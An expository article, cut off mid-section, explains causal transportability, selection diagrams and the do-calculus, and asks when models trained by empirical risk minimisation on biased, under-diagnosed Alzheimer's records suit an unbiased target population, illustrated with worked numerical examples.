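# When a model trained on biased data suits an unbiased population: causal transportability and empirical risk minimisation

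## What ordinary training learns, and how causal diagrams describe a population

Causal transportability is the branch of causal inference concerned with when a finding from one population holds in another. In *External Validity*, Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) described it as a licence to transfer experimental results to a new population in which researchers can only observe. The same problem arises when a predictive model learns from one population, the training population (P), and has to work on another, the target population (P*). These may be patients at two hospitals, but the target population may also be imaginary. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) treat fairness this way when they ask how well a model would do in a population without the unfair processes that shaped its training data. A quantity in the target population is transportable if researchers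 can compute it from the available data and the stated causal assumptions.

American health records undercount Alzheimer's disease because doctors miss many patients, and they miss more in some groups than in others. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the share of patients diagnosed at UCLA Health, a Los Angeles hospital system, with the share expected from long-running cohort studies.

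| Group | Expected rate | Diagnosed at UCLA | Diagnosed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| Non-Hispanic African American | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Hispanic Latino | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

The expected rates come from people other than UCLA's patients, so the last column is only a rough guide. Claims data from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, show a similar pattern. African Americans are almost twice as likely as white Americans to have the disease, but only 34% more likely to have the diagnosis.

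Suppose a hospital trains a model on such records to find patients with Alzheimer's, but wants it to suit a population where doctors diagnose every group equally well. The records describe P, but the hospital cares about P*. Tran and colleagues trained ordinary models that counted every undiagnosed patient as healthy. These models found 39% to 53% of the cases, depending on the group and the model. Related diagnoses and medications served as proxies for missed diagnoses.

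### What empirical risk minimisation converges to

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The set-up in Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, has inputs $x$ that come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution $P(x)$, and outputs $y$ that follow a distribution $P(y \mid x)$, also fixed and unknown. One would like the function $f$ with the lowest risk, meaning the lowest expected loss $L$ over the whole population:

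$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[L(Y, f(X))]$$

Nobody can compute this without knowing P, so ERM puts the average over the $n$ training examples in its place:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

If the empirical risk converges to the true risk uniformly over all the candidate functions, then as $n$ grows, the risk of the chosen function approaches the lowest risk among them. Both risks are under P, and the argument doesn't involve the target population.

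What the best function looks like depends on the loss. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) contains a short proof for the two usual ones. Fix an input $x$, let $\eta = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, and let the model predict the probability $p$. The expected squared loss is

$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = \eta(1-\eta) + (p-\eta)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is zero only at $p = \eta$. Cross-entropy, which *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) describes as the main loss for training deep neural networks, has the same unique minimum. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, ERM approaches $P(Y \mid X)$, the conditional distribution of the label in the training population.

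The label $Y$, which is what the dataset records about a patient's condition, can differ from the actual condition $Z$. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 30 of them have Alzheimer's but only 10 have the diagnosis. Then $\eta$ is 0.1. A model that predicts 0.1 has an expected squared loss of 0.09, while a model that predicts 0.3, the correct probability of disease, has a loss of 0.13. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.1, and more data of the same kind brings it closer.

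A held-out test set from the same source does not reveal the problem, because it repeats the comparison of 0.09 with 0.13 and the correct model again does worse. Such test data are IID (independent and identically distributed). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that testing on IID data supports a guarantee only about average performance on future data from the training distribution. One of their examples is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The marks are excellent evidence within P, but they are no use in a clinic where the model is supposed to help make that judgement.

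The main finding of D'Amour and colleagues qualifies the large-sample result. Models with equally good held-out scores can behave very differently on other data, even if they differ only in the random seed used in training. ERM determines a model's predictions only for inputs that P actually produces, and only in the large-sample limit.

Measuring how biased labels affect a model's accuracy in the target population requires labels from that population. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, had such labels because they introduced the bias themselves. In a series of medical image datasets, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on the original labels. Accuracy for that group fell most where a patient's group was easy to identify from the image, and they found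 no significant loss where groups were harder to tell apart. A model that cannot recognise the mislabelled group has to treat all patients alike, and most of its training labels were still correct. ERM therefore does not always reproduce the full bias in its training labels, but the hospital could not determine from the training data alone whether its model had done so.

### Causal diagrams and structural causal models

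ERM does not require an account of why $X$ and $Y$ are associated in P, but anyone who wants to use the model in P* needs one, because some of the processes that generate the data will change and others will stay the same.

A structural causal model describes those processes as a list of assignments. Each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and a background term. The background terms stand for everything outside the model and have a probability distribution. The causal diagram represents this list with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It leaves the functions unspecified, so one diagram is compatible with many distributions.

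A pair of toy models in Windows on Theory's *Causality and Fairness* (2021) uses three variables: whether a person exercises ($E$), is overweight ($W$) and has heart disease ($H$). In the first model:

- A fair coin decides $E$.
- People who exercise are neither overweight nor ill.
- People who do not exercise are overweight with probability 1/2 and, independently of that, ill with probability 1/2.

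The diagram is $W \leftarrow E \rightarrow H$. The arrow that is missing between $W$ and $H$ matters as much as the two that are there. It is the assumption that, among people with the same exercise habits, changing their weight would do nothing to their hearts. (This is a toy population, not medical advice.)

In the second model, weight affects exercise. A quarter of people are overweight and never exercise, and the others exercise with probability 2/3. Heart disease depends on exercise as before, so the diagram is now $W \rightarrow E \rightarrow H$. The two models give the same probability for every combination of $E$, $W$ and $H$.

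No amount of data from the undisturbed population can distinguish the two models, but they give different results when somebody intervenes. Making everyone stop exercising means replacing the assignment for $E$ with $E := 0$ and leaving the other assignments alone, which Pearl and Bareinboim write as $do(E=0)$. In the first model, this raises the overweight share from 1/4 to 1/2. In the second, the share stays at 1/4 because weight was settled before exercise.

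A change of population works in much the same way. P* has a different assignment for one or more variables and shares the rest with P. Selection diagrams, the main tool of transportability theory, are causal diagrams with extra nodes that mark which assignments may differ.

### Reading independence off a diagram

A causal diagram also tells the reader which variables must be statistically independent. The rule is d-separation. It looks at the paths between two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and asks whether something blocks each path. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at people who share the same value of it. There are three patterns to know:

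- **Chain**, $W \rightarrow E \rightarrow H$. The path is open, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks it.
- **Fork**, $W \leftarrow E \rightarrow H$. This behaves like the chain. In the toy population a quarter of people have heart disease, but half of the overweight do. Among people who do not exercise the rate is one half whatever their weight.
- **Collider**, two arrows that meet at a common effect. The path is blocked to begin with. Conditioning on the common effect, or on anything further down that it causes, opens it.

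If a set of variables blocks every path between two others, those two are independent given the set in every distribution the diagram can produce.

Colliders are easy to overlook because a dataset may already condition on one before anyone analyses it. Jones and colleagues give the example of bladder cancer, with age and smoking as separate causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a population contains 1,000 young smokers, 1,000 young non-smokers, 1,000 old smokers and 1,000 old non-smokers, so that age and smoking are unrelated. If 2 of the young non-smokers, 10 of the young smokers, 10 of the old non-smokers and 18 of the old smokers develop the cancer, a cancer registry will hold 40 people. Of the 12 young patients, 10 smoke (83%), compared with 18 of the 28 old patients (64%). A researcher who had only the registry would conclude that young people smoke more than old people.

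The inclusion variable $I$ indicates whether a person entered the dataset. The diagram here is age → cancer ← smoking, with another arrow from cancer to $I$. Everyone in the registry has $I = 1$, so every calculation on the registry conditions on an effect of cancer, the collider. This opens the path between age and smoking, which allows an association between them without guaranteeing one. For example, if 50 of the old smokers had developed the cancer, 83% of the people in the registry would have been smokers at both ages.

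### The under-diagnosed group as a diagram

The hospital's problem has four variables. $A$ is the sensitive attribute, here race or ethnicity; $Z$ is the condition; $X$ is the input, here the patient's record; and $Y$ is the label. The condition affects both the record and the label. Under-diagnosis adds a path from $A$ to $Y$ that does not pass through the condition.

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, traced one such route. Many clinical datasets take their labels from test results and count untested patients as negative. Let $T$ record whether a clinician ordered the test, a decision that depends on $A$ and $X$. With an accurate test, $Y$ equals $Z$ for tested patients and 0 for everyone else. If the decision depends on nothing else, d-separation makes $T$ and $Z$ independent given $X$ and $A$, and so

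$$P(Y=1 \mid x, a) = P(T=1 \mid x, a)\; P(Z=1 \mid x, a)$$

Patients with the same record and the same 30% risk then get positive labels at different rates. If clinicians test 80% of such patients in one group and a third in the other, the positive label rates are 24% and 10%. In a target population where everyone gets the test, both rates would be 30%.

A model can rank patients equally well in two groups even if one group is tested more often than the other. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens show that this is expected when the groups have the same distribution of records and the same risk for each record, because the model then cannot tell the groups apart. They think these conditions are unlikely in practice.

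There is some direct evidence on the arrow from $A$ to $T$. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. At the Boston hospital, clinicians ordered a complete blood count in 63.0% of White patients' visits and 61.3% of Black patients', and blood cultures in 10.3% and 9.5%. They ordered tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, more often for Black patients, in 19.3% of visits against 17.2% for White patients. These gaps are much smaller than the one in the invented example, and their direction depends on the test, so we can't assume that one group is under-tested for everything.

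### Kinds of shift

Machine learning has its own terms for differences between P and P*, based on which part of the joint distribution changes. The definitions and examples here follow *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

| Shift | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
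| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | The disease is commoner at the second hospital, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift, a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A new treatment protocol changes the outcomes of similar patients |

Under covariate shift, the large-sample limit of ERM is still correct, at least for the kinds of patient that P contains. Under label shift, a change in how common the disease is also changes how likely a patient with a given symptom is to be ill. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. If 10% of patients are ill, 47% of those with the symptom have the disease; if 30% are ill, 77% do. A model trained at the first rate therefore gives the wrong probabilities at the second, but Bayes' rule can correct them once the new rate is known.

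A change in $P(Y \mid X)$ is hard to handle when it has no such structure behind it. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) discuss hospitals that would label the same image differently, and see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling differs. Without those assumptions, someone may have to annotate the images again.

The names describe the symptom but not its cause. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators reweight the training patients to resemble the new ones, a standard remedy for covariate shift, but it hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

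The Alzheimer's records pose the same difficulty. A label rate of 10% among patients with a given record could mean a 30% risk with one patient in three tested, or a 10% risk with everybody tested. ERM returns 10% either way, but the right answer for the target population in the first case is 30%. A dataset that holds only $X$, $A$ and $Y$ looks the same in both cases, so the hospital has to know something about how its clinicians order tests. It also has to decide which differences between groups belong in P* at all, which is the question of fair and unfair pathways.

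## A trial in Los Angeles applied to New York: how transportability is decided

Pearl and Bareinboim explain transportability with a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Researchers want to use its results in New York City, where they can observe people but cannot experiment on them. $X$ is the treatment, $Y$ is the outcome, and $Z$ is a third variable that the researchers measure in both cities. Its distribution is different in New York. What they should do about this depends on what $Z$ is, and the example has three versions.

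### Age, language skill or a biomarker

In the first version $Z$ is age, and New Yorkers are older. If people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, the researchers can average the trial's age-specific results over New York's ages:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

The first factor comes from the trial, and the second can come from a census. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 in the old. Los Angeles is half young and half old, so the effect there is 20 points. If New York is 20% young and 80% old, the effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points. This method is called standardisation, and demographers have used it for a century.

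In the second version, $Z$ is language skill. Skill affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which nobody recorded. Suppose the figures are the same as before: the effect is 10 points at low skill and 30 at high skill, and half of Los Angeles and 80% of New York are highly skilled. Weighting these effects by New York's skill levels gives 26 again, but that may not be the effect in New York.

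Here is one population that would produce the Los Angeles figures. Half the people are old. The treatment helps the young by 7.5 points and the old by 32.5, and 10% of the young and 90% of the old are highly skilled. New York could then differ in either of two ways:

| What differs in New York | Share who are old | Highly skilled, young / old | Highly skilled overall | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
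| People acquire language skills earlier | 50% | 65% / 95% | 80% | 20 points |
| The population is older | 87.5% | 10% / 90% | 80% | 29.4 points |

In the first case the right formula is the simplest one possible:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

Reweighting by skill gives 26, which is wrong in both cases. The method wrongly assumes that equally skilled people respond alike in the two cities. Age determines how people respond, and if New Yorkers acquire skills earlier, only 59% of the highly skilled there are old, compared with 90% in Los Angeles.

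In the third version $Z$ is a biomarker, such as blood pressure, that lies on the path from treatment to outcome. Suppose the treatment normalises it less often in New York, but recovery depends on treatment and marker in the same way in both cities (again with invented numbers):

| | Marker normal, Los Angeles | Marker normal, New York | Recovery if normal | Recovery if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
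| Treated | 75% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Untreated | 25% | 25% | 70% | 30% |

In Los Angeles 80% of the treated and 40% of the untreated recover, an effect of 40 points. In New York the rates are 70% and 40%, so the effect is 30 points. Carrying the Los Angeles result over unchanged would give 40. The age formula would give 20, because it applies one marker distribution to treated and untreated alike and so removes the part of the effect that goes through the marker. The correct formula weights by the marker distribution at each level of treatment in New York:

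$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)$$

The answer for the biomarker would change if the gap had a different explanation. If the marker responds to treatment just as it does in Los Angeles, but more New Yorkers choose to take the treatment, the trial result carries over unchanged, as Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) point out in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*.

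In all these cases the researchers see that $P(z)$ and $P^*(z)$ differ. The formula depends on which mechanism produced the difference, and the researchers cannot determine that from the two distributions of $Z$ alone.

### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram adds this information to the causal diagram that the two populations share. It has an arrow from a selection variable $S$ to every variable whose assignment or background term might differ between them. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that the same mechanism produces the variable in both populations. If every variable has an $S$ pointing at it, the populations have no known mechanism in common and the trial is no help. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which both populations have the same variables and causal diagram.

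Moving from P to P* then means conditioning on a different value of $S$:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$$

Whether a result carries over has become a question about independence from $S$, which d-separation can answer. The versions of the example have these diagrams, apart from arrows that they share:

- **Age:** $S \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$
- **Skill, acquired earlier in New York:** $S \rightarrow Z \leftarrow \text{age} \rightarrow Y$
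- **Skill, in an older New York:** $S \rightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow Y$, with $\text{age} \rightarrow Z$
- **Biomarker:** $S \rightarrow Z \rightarrow Y$, with $X \rightarrow Z$

To check a diagram, researchers first delete every arrow into $X$, because randomisation alone decides who gets the treatment in a trial. A set of variables is S-admissible if, together with $X$, it blocks every path from $S$ to $Y$ in the remaining diagram. If researchers have measured an S-admissible set of pre-treatment variables, the effect is transportable and the age formula is correct with that set in place of $Z$.

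Age is S-admissible because it blocks the chain from $S$ to $Y$. If New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier, skill is a collider, so the path is already blocked, the empty set is S-admissible, and the overall effect carries over. Conditioning on skill would open the path, so the skill-specific effects do not carry over. If New Yorkers are older instead, $S$ reaches $Y$ through age, and no measured variable can block the path.

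A transportable effect is called directly transportable if it is the same in both populations. This holds whenever $S$ points only at the treatment, since randomisation removes any difference in who would have chosen it. An effect is called trivially transportable if researchers can compute it from observations of the target population alone. In the diagram $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$, where $X$ and $Y$ have no common cause, the effect in New York is $P^*(y \mid x)$.

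A single hidden cause can change whether an effect is transportable. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, discuss a randomised programme that gave schools in two Indian cities, Mumbai and Vadodara, an extra teacher for children who had fallen behind. The effects on mathematics were similar in both cities, but the effect on language was weaker in Mumbai, where families were richer and children already read better. If income affects achievement and is the only difference between the cities, reweighting the Vadodara results by Mumbai's income distribution gives the effect in Mumbai.

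Suppose that income and achievement also share an unmeasured cause, perhaps the parents' education. Income is then a collider on the path $S \rightarrow \text{income} \leftarrow \text{education} \rightarrow \text{achievement}$, so conditioning on income opens this path. Families with the same income in the two cities will tend to differ in education, and their children may therefore respond differently to the extra teacher. Without conditioning on income, the path $S \rightarrow \text{income} \rightarrow \text{achievement}$ stays open. No formula can transport the effect in this diagram.

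### The do-calculus criterion

S-admissibility does not cover every case. The general method is the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the $do$ operator. Each rule applies when a d-separation condition holds in an altered diagram. In the rules, $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$ are any disjoint sets of variables.

| Rule | What it permits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $P(y \mid do(x), z, w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$ | $Y$ is independent of $Z$ given $X$ and $W$, after deleting arrows into $X$ |
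| 2 | $P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), z, w)$ | The same, after deleting arrows into $X$ and out of $Z$ |
| 3 | $P(y \mid do(x), do(z), w) = P(y \mid do(x), w)$ | The same, after deleting arrows into $X$ and into those members of $Z$ that are not causes, direct or indirect, of $W$ |

An effect is transportable if these rules can turn $P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$ into an expression in which no term contains both $S$ and a $do$. Terms with a $do$ but no $S$ come from the trial, and terms with $S$ but no $do$ come from observing the target population.

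The biomarker formula takes three steps. Splitting the effect by the value of the marker gives

$$P(y \mid do(x), s^*) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\; P(z \mid do(x), s^*)$$

The marker and the treatment together block every path from $S$ to $Y$, so Rule 1 removes $s^*$ from the first factor. Nothing unmeasured affects both the treatment and the marker, so Rule 2 replaces $do(x)$ with $x$ in the second factor. The second factor is then $P(z \mid x, s^*)$, which is $P^*(z \mid x)$, the marker distribution among New Yorkers observed with treatment status $x$. The derivation holds even if a hidden variable affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, which would make a direct comparison of treated and untreated New Yorkers misleading.

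In 2012 Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the criterion is necessary as well as sufficient for causal effects of the form $P^*(y \mid do(x))$. This property is called completeness. If no sequence of rules separates $S$ from the $do$, then no formula exists, and researchers need further assumptions or data. The proof doesn't show how to find the right sequence. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) provides an algorithm for this, which breaks the problem into smaller effects. It tries to transport each one directly from the trial or compute it from observations of the target population. The algorithm returns a correct formula whenever one exists.

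Later work extended the theory to other kinds of evidence. Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, proved completeness for interventions that change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. Researchers may also have several source populations, each supplying a different factor of the formula. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls an average outcome transportable in that setting if it has the same value in every collection of structural causal models compatible with the source data and the diagram.

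### Proving that no formula exists

Under the last definition, we can prove that an effect is not transportable by finding two models that fit the selection diagram and match on all the available information, but give different values for the effect in P*. The available information includes observations of P, every possible experiment in P, and observations of P*.

Bareinboim and Pearl do this for the smallest diagram in which transport fails. The treatment affects recovery, a hidden trait $U$ affects both, and $S$ points at recovery. All the variables are binary, and a fair coin decides $U$. In both models people with $U=1$ choose the treatment and people with $U=0$ don't. With $S=0$ for Los Angeles and $S=1$ for New York, the assignments for recovery are:

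- **Model 1:** $Y = (X \oplus U) \oplus S$
- **Model 2:** $Y = (X \oplus U) \lor S$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "one or the other but not both", and $\lor$ means "at least one". In Los Angeles, both models reduce to $Y = X \oplus U$, so people recover only if they get the opposite of what they would have chosen. In New York, people in Model 1 recover only if they get what they would have chosen, and in Model 2 everybody recovers regardless of treatment. Both models are medically implausible but consistent with the diagram.

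| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, people choose | Nobody recovers | Nobody recovers |
| Los Angeles, trial | Half recover in each arm | Half recover in each arm |
| New York, people choose | Everybody recovers | Everybody recovers |
| New York, everybody gets the treatment | Half recover | Everybody recovers |

The researchers can fill in the first three rows, which are the same for both models, but they want the fourth. Neither a larger trial in Los Angeles nor more observations in New York would help, because both models would fit that data even if it were perfect.

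### Transporting a predictor

A model trained by ERM estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, where $X$ is now the input and $Y$ the label. This quantity involves no intervention, but whether it holds in another population is much the same question. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) calls this statistical transportability. The problem is to decide whether full data from $P$, measurements of only some variables in $P^*$, and the causal diagrams together determine $P^*(y \mid x)$.

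Their example is a company that wants to predict purchases ($Y$) from the type of advertisement a customer saw ($X$), and is about to enter a new country. Age ($W$) affects both which advertisement people see and whether they buy. If the countries differ only in their age distributions, the company needs the new country's census and this formula:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_w P(y \mid x, w)\, P(x \mid w)\, P^*(w)}{\sum_w P(x \mid w)\, P^*(w)}$$

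Suppose the website shows a video advertisement to 80% of young visitors and 20% of old ones, and that 10% of the young and 5% of the old who see it buy the product. With equal numbers of young and old visitors, 9% of the people who see the video buy. In a country where 20% of visitors are young, 7.5% do. The formula for the Los Angeles trial would give 6%, the share of people who would buy if the company showed the video to everyone. A predictor has to account for who actually sees the video, and young people are still overrepresented in that group.

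If the company has changed how it chooses advertisements, it has to replace $P(x \mid w)$ with the new policy. If buying behaviour differs, perhaps because people in the new country are poorer, it has to learn $P^*(y \mid x)$ from scratch. Correa and Bareinboim developed the first complete algorithm for deciding such questions in any diagram.

The most important case for ordinary training is the one in which no correction is necessary. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call a predictor stable if it is independent of the selection variables, which is the predictive counterpart of direct transportability. For a model of $P(Y \mid X)$, the test is whether $X$ blocks every path between $S$ and $Y$. If it does, then

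$$P^*(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid X, s^*) = P(Y \mid X)$$

Unlike the test for a causal effect, this one leaves the arrows into $X$ in place, because nobody has randomised the inputs. The results for the simplest diagrams are:

| Diagram | Does $X$ separate $S$ from $Y$? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| $S \rightarrow X \rightarrow Y$ | Yes, $X$ blocks the chain | $P(Y \mid X)$ carries over unchanged |
| $X \rightarrow Y \leftarrow S$ | No, $S$ points directly at $Y$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ may change in any way |
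| $S \rightarrow Y \rightarrow X$ | No, $S$ points directly at $Y$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ may change, but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not |
| $S \rightarrow X \leftarrow Y$ | No, $X$ is a collider | $P(Y \mid X)$ may change, but $P(Y)$ does not |

The first diagram produces covariate shift. The second doesn't show that the two populations share anything about the labelling, so the researchers need labels from P* or a more detailed account of what changed. The third produces label shift, which Bayes' rule can correct. The fourth has the same $S \rightarrow X$ arrow as the first, but the test fails because $Y$ causes $X$, as when a disease looks different on a new scanner. When the test fails, the two conditional probabilities could still be equal, but the diagram doesn't guarantee it.

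A variable that has no effect on the label can also make a predictor unreliable. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking causes lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers to lower their risk of heart disease. The records don't include smoking. Hospitals have different prescription policies, so $S$ points at aspirin.

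Suppose half the patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of other patients have lung cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of others, 9.1% of aspirin takers have the disease. At a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, the figure is 5.5%. Aspirin is a collider on the path $S \rightarrow \text{aspirin} \leftarrow \text{smoking} \rightarrow \text{cancer}$, and using it as a model input opens that path. Removing aspirin from the inputs is not enough if chest pain remains, because aspirin relieves chest pain and conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path.

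Adding a variable can also help. The advertising company had to correct for the new country's ages because its predictor used only the type of advertisement. If the model also takes age as an input, $X$ and $W$ together block the path from $S$, and $P(y \mid x, w)$ stays the same in the new country, even if the policy for choosing advertisements changes. The test therefore applies to a particular set of inputs and has to be repeated when they change.

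The hospital that wants to find undiagnosed Alzheimer's patients has a model that fails the test. In its target population doctors test everyone, so $S$ points at the testing decision $T$, and $T$ affects the label. Neither the patient's record $x$ nor the group $a$ blocks that path. But here the diagram is detailed enough to supply a correction. If the earlier formula for label rates under unequal testing holds, and the risk of disease given the record and the group is the same in P and P*, then dividing by the testing rate recovers that risk:

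$$P^*(Y=1 \mid x, a) = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, a)}{P(T=1 \mid x, a)}$$

The hospital can use the formula only if it knows the testing rates and every kind of patient has some chance of being tested.

### Coverage and the model class

Even when $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in both populations, ERM needs two more things to arrive at the right predictor for P*.

The training data must cover the target population's inputs. If the training population contains nobody over 80, the model has no examples from which to learn $P(Y \mid X)$ for 85-year-olds, even if it is the same in both populations. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026) assumes, when combining a study with a target population, that every subgroup in the target also appears in the source, though not necessarily in the same proportion. In the formal version, which *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026) uses in its transport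 rule, any set of values that has zero probability in the source must also have zero probability in the target. Correa and Bareinboim assume that every combination of values has positive probability. Real training sets are finite, so a group with very few examples can be nearly as much of a problem as one with none.

The second requirement is that the model class, the set of functions that training can choose from, must be flexible enough to contain the true relationship. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10% in the young and 30% in the old in both populations, with the same age mixes as in the Los Angeles example. A model that can make a separate prediction for each age group learns 10% and 30%, which are correct in both populations. A model that can only predict one number for everybody learns 20% from the training data, but the best single number for the target population is 26%.

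Reweighting each training example by $P^*(x)/P(x)$, which is 0.4 for the young and 1.6 for the old, corrects this, and the restricted model then learns 26%. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states the general rule for regression. If the model class includes the true regression function, ordinary training on the source data finds the best predictor for the target as the data grow; otherwise, the function that is best on the source distribution may do badly on the target.

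Unnecessary reweighting can increase the amount of data needed for training. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) compares weighted maximum likelihood with the unweighted kind, which includes training with cross-entropy. For a large set of problems in which the model class contains the true model, the paper proves that the unweighted method matches the best error rate any algorithm could guarantee and needs less data than the weighted one. Weighting is optimal in certain worst cases where the class does not contain the true model.

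The flexibility of large neural networks suggests that they seldom need weights, but doesn't prove it. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which weighting by class affected a network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the positive from the negative examples. The paper also notes that even very flexible models can be misspecified, and that systematic studies of this case were missing. A hospital with a large network can still reasonably start without weights.

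### Selection variables and inclusion in the dataset

The selection variable $S$ is easy to confuse with the inclusion variable $I$, and many papers use the letter $S$ for both. $S$ marks a mechanism that differs between two populations, while $I$ records which members of one population entered the dataset. Hünermund and Bareinboim point out that arrows only point out of $S$ and only point into $I$.

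With $I$, the target is usually the whole population from which the dataset came. A model trained on the dataset learns $P(Y \mid X, I=1)$. Hünermund and Bareinboim report a theorem that this equals $P(Y \mid X)$, for every distribution the diagram allows, exactly when $X$ separates $Y$ from $I$. The test resembles the one for $S$, but different diagrams pass it. If a clinic recruits people by age and the model uses age as an input, this selection does no harm. If people with the disease are more likely to enter the dataset than others with the same inputs, the diagram has an arrow from $Y$ to $I$ and the test fails.

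Their main example is an economic study in which James Heckman estimated earnings from data on 2,253 working women interviewed in 1967. Researchers can observe a market wage only for women who have a job. If unmeasured factors affect both a woman's wage and whether she takes a job, researchers cannot tell from the wages of working women what the others would have earned.

The formula in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) shows what is missing. With $\pi = P(I=1 \mid x)$,

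$$P(Y \mid x) = \pi\, P(Y \mid x, I=1) + (1-\pi)\, P(Y \mid x, I=0)$$

Suppose 60% of the people with a given input are in the dataset, and 30% of them are ill, compared with 10% of those outside it. The illness rate among everyone with that input is 22%, but ERM returns 30%. The dataset contains no information about the rate among people outside it, so the researchers must get that rate from another source or justify an assumption about it.

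### What the theory takes for granted

Transportability theory takes a selection diagram as given. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that drawing one takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because researchers have to judge which mechanisms two populations share as well as what causes what. The data may not reveal a mistake in these judgments. In their 2011 paper, they note that a change in one mechanism can spread through the joint distribution and look like a change somewhere else, and that P and P* can be identical even when the mechanisms behind them differ.

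They also leave out sampling error, measurement error, selection into the dataset and uncertainty about the diagram itself. Their formulas use exact probabilities, but a hospital has only estimates from a limited number of patients. A correct transport formula can still give a poor answer if, for example, it depends on the results for an age group with few patients in the trial.

The theory allows every variable to change the effect of every other, so a verdict of "not transportable" means only that the diagram and the data do not determine the answer. Researchers who assume more, for instance that the effects of two variables add together, can sometimes transport such a result, and in other cases they can at least bound it.

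## Age and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans: fair pathways, and why ordinary training is right for them

Some differences between groups in medical data come from unequal treatment, and others are facts about the disease. Alzheimer's is much more common in old people than in young people, and a diagnostic model that did not account for this would be a worse model. Jones and colleagues proposed a way to handle both kinds of difference in a 2023 preprint, which was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. They ask which differences would exist in an unbiased population, and then whether a model trained on the actual data would work well there. Their example of a difference worth keeping is the effect of age in a model that predicts patients' outcomes from brain scans.

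### What age adds to a scan

Suppose that 5% of a clinic's younger patients and 30% of its older ones have Alzheimer's, and that a certain finding is four times as likely on the scan of someone with the disease. It appears in 40% of patients who have Alzheimer's and 10% of those who don't, whatever their age. With 1,000 patients in each age group, these invented rates give:

| | Younger | Older | Both groups |
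|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| Have the disease and the finding | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Have the finding but not the disease | 95 | 70 | 165 |
| Risk of disease, given the finding | 17% | 63% | 46% |

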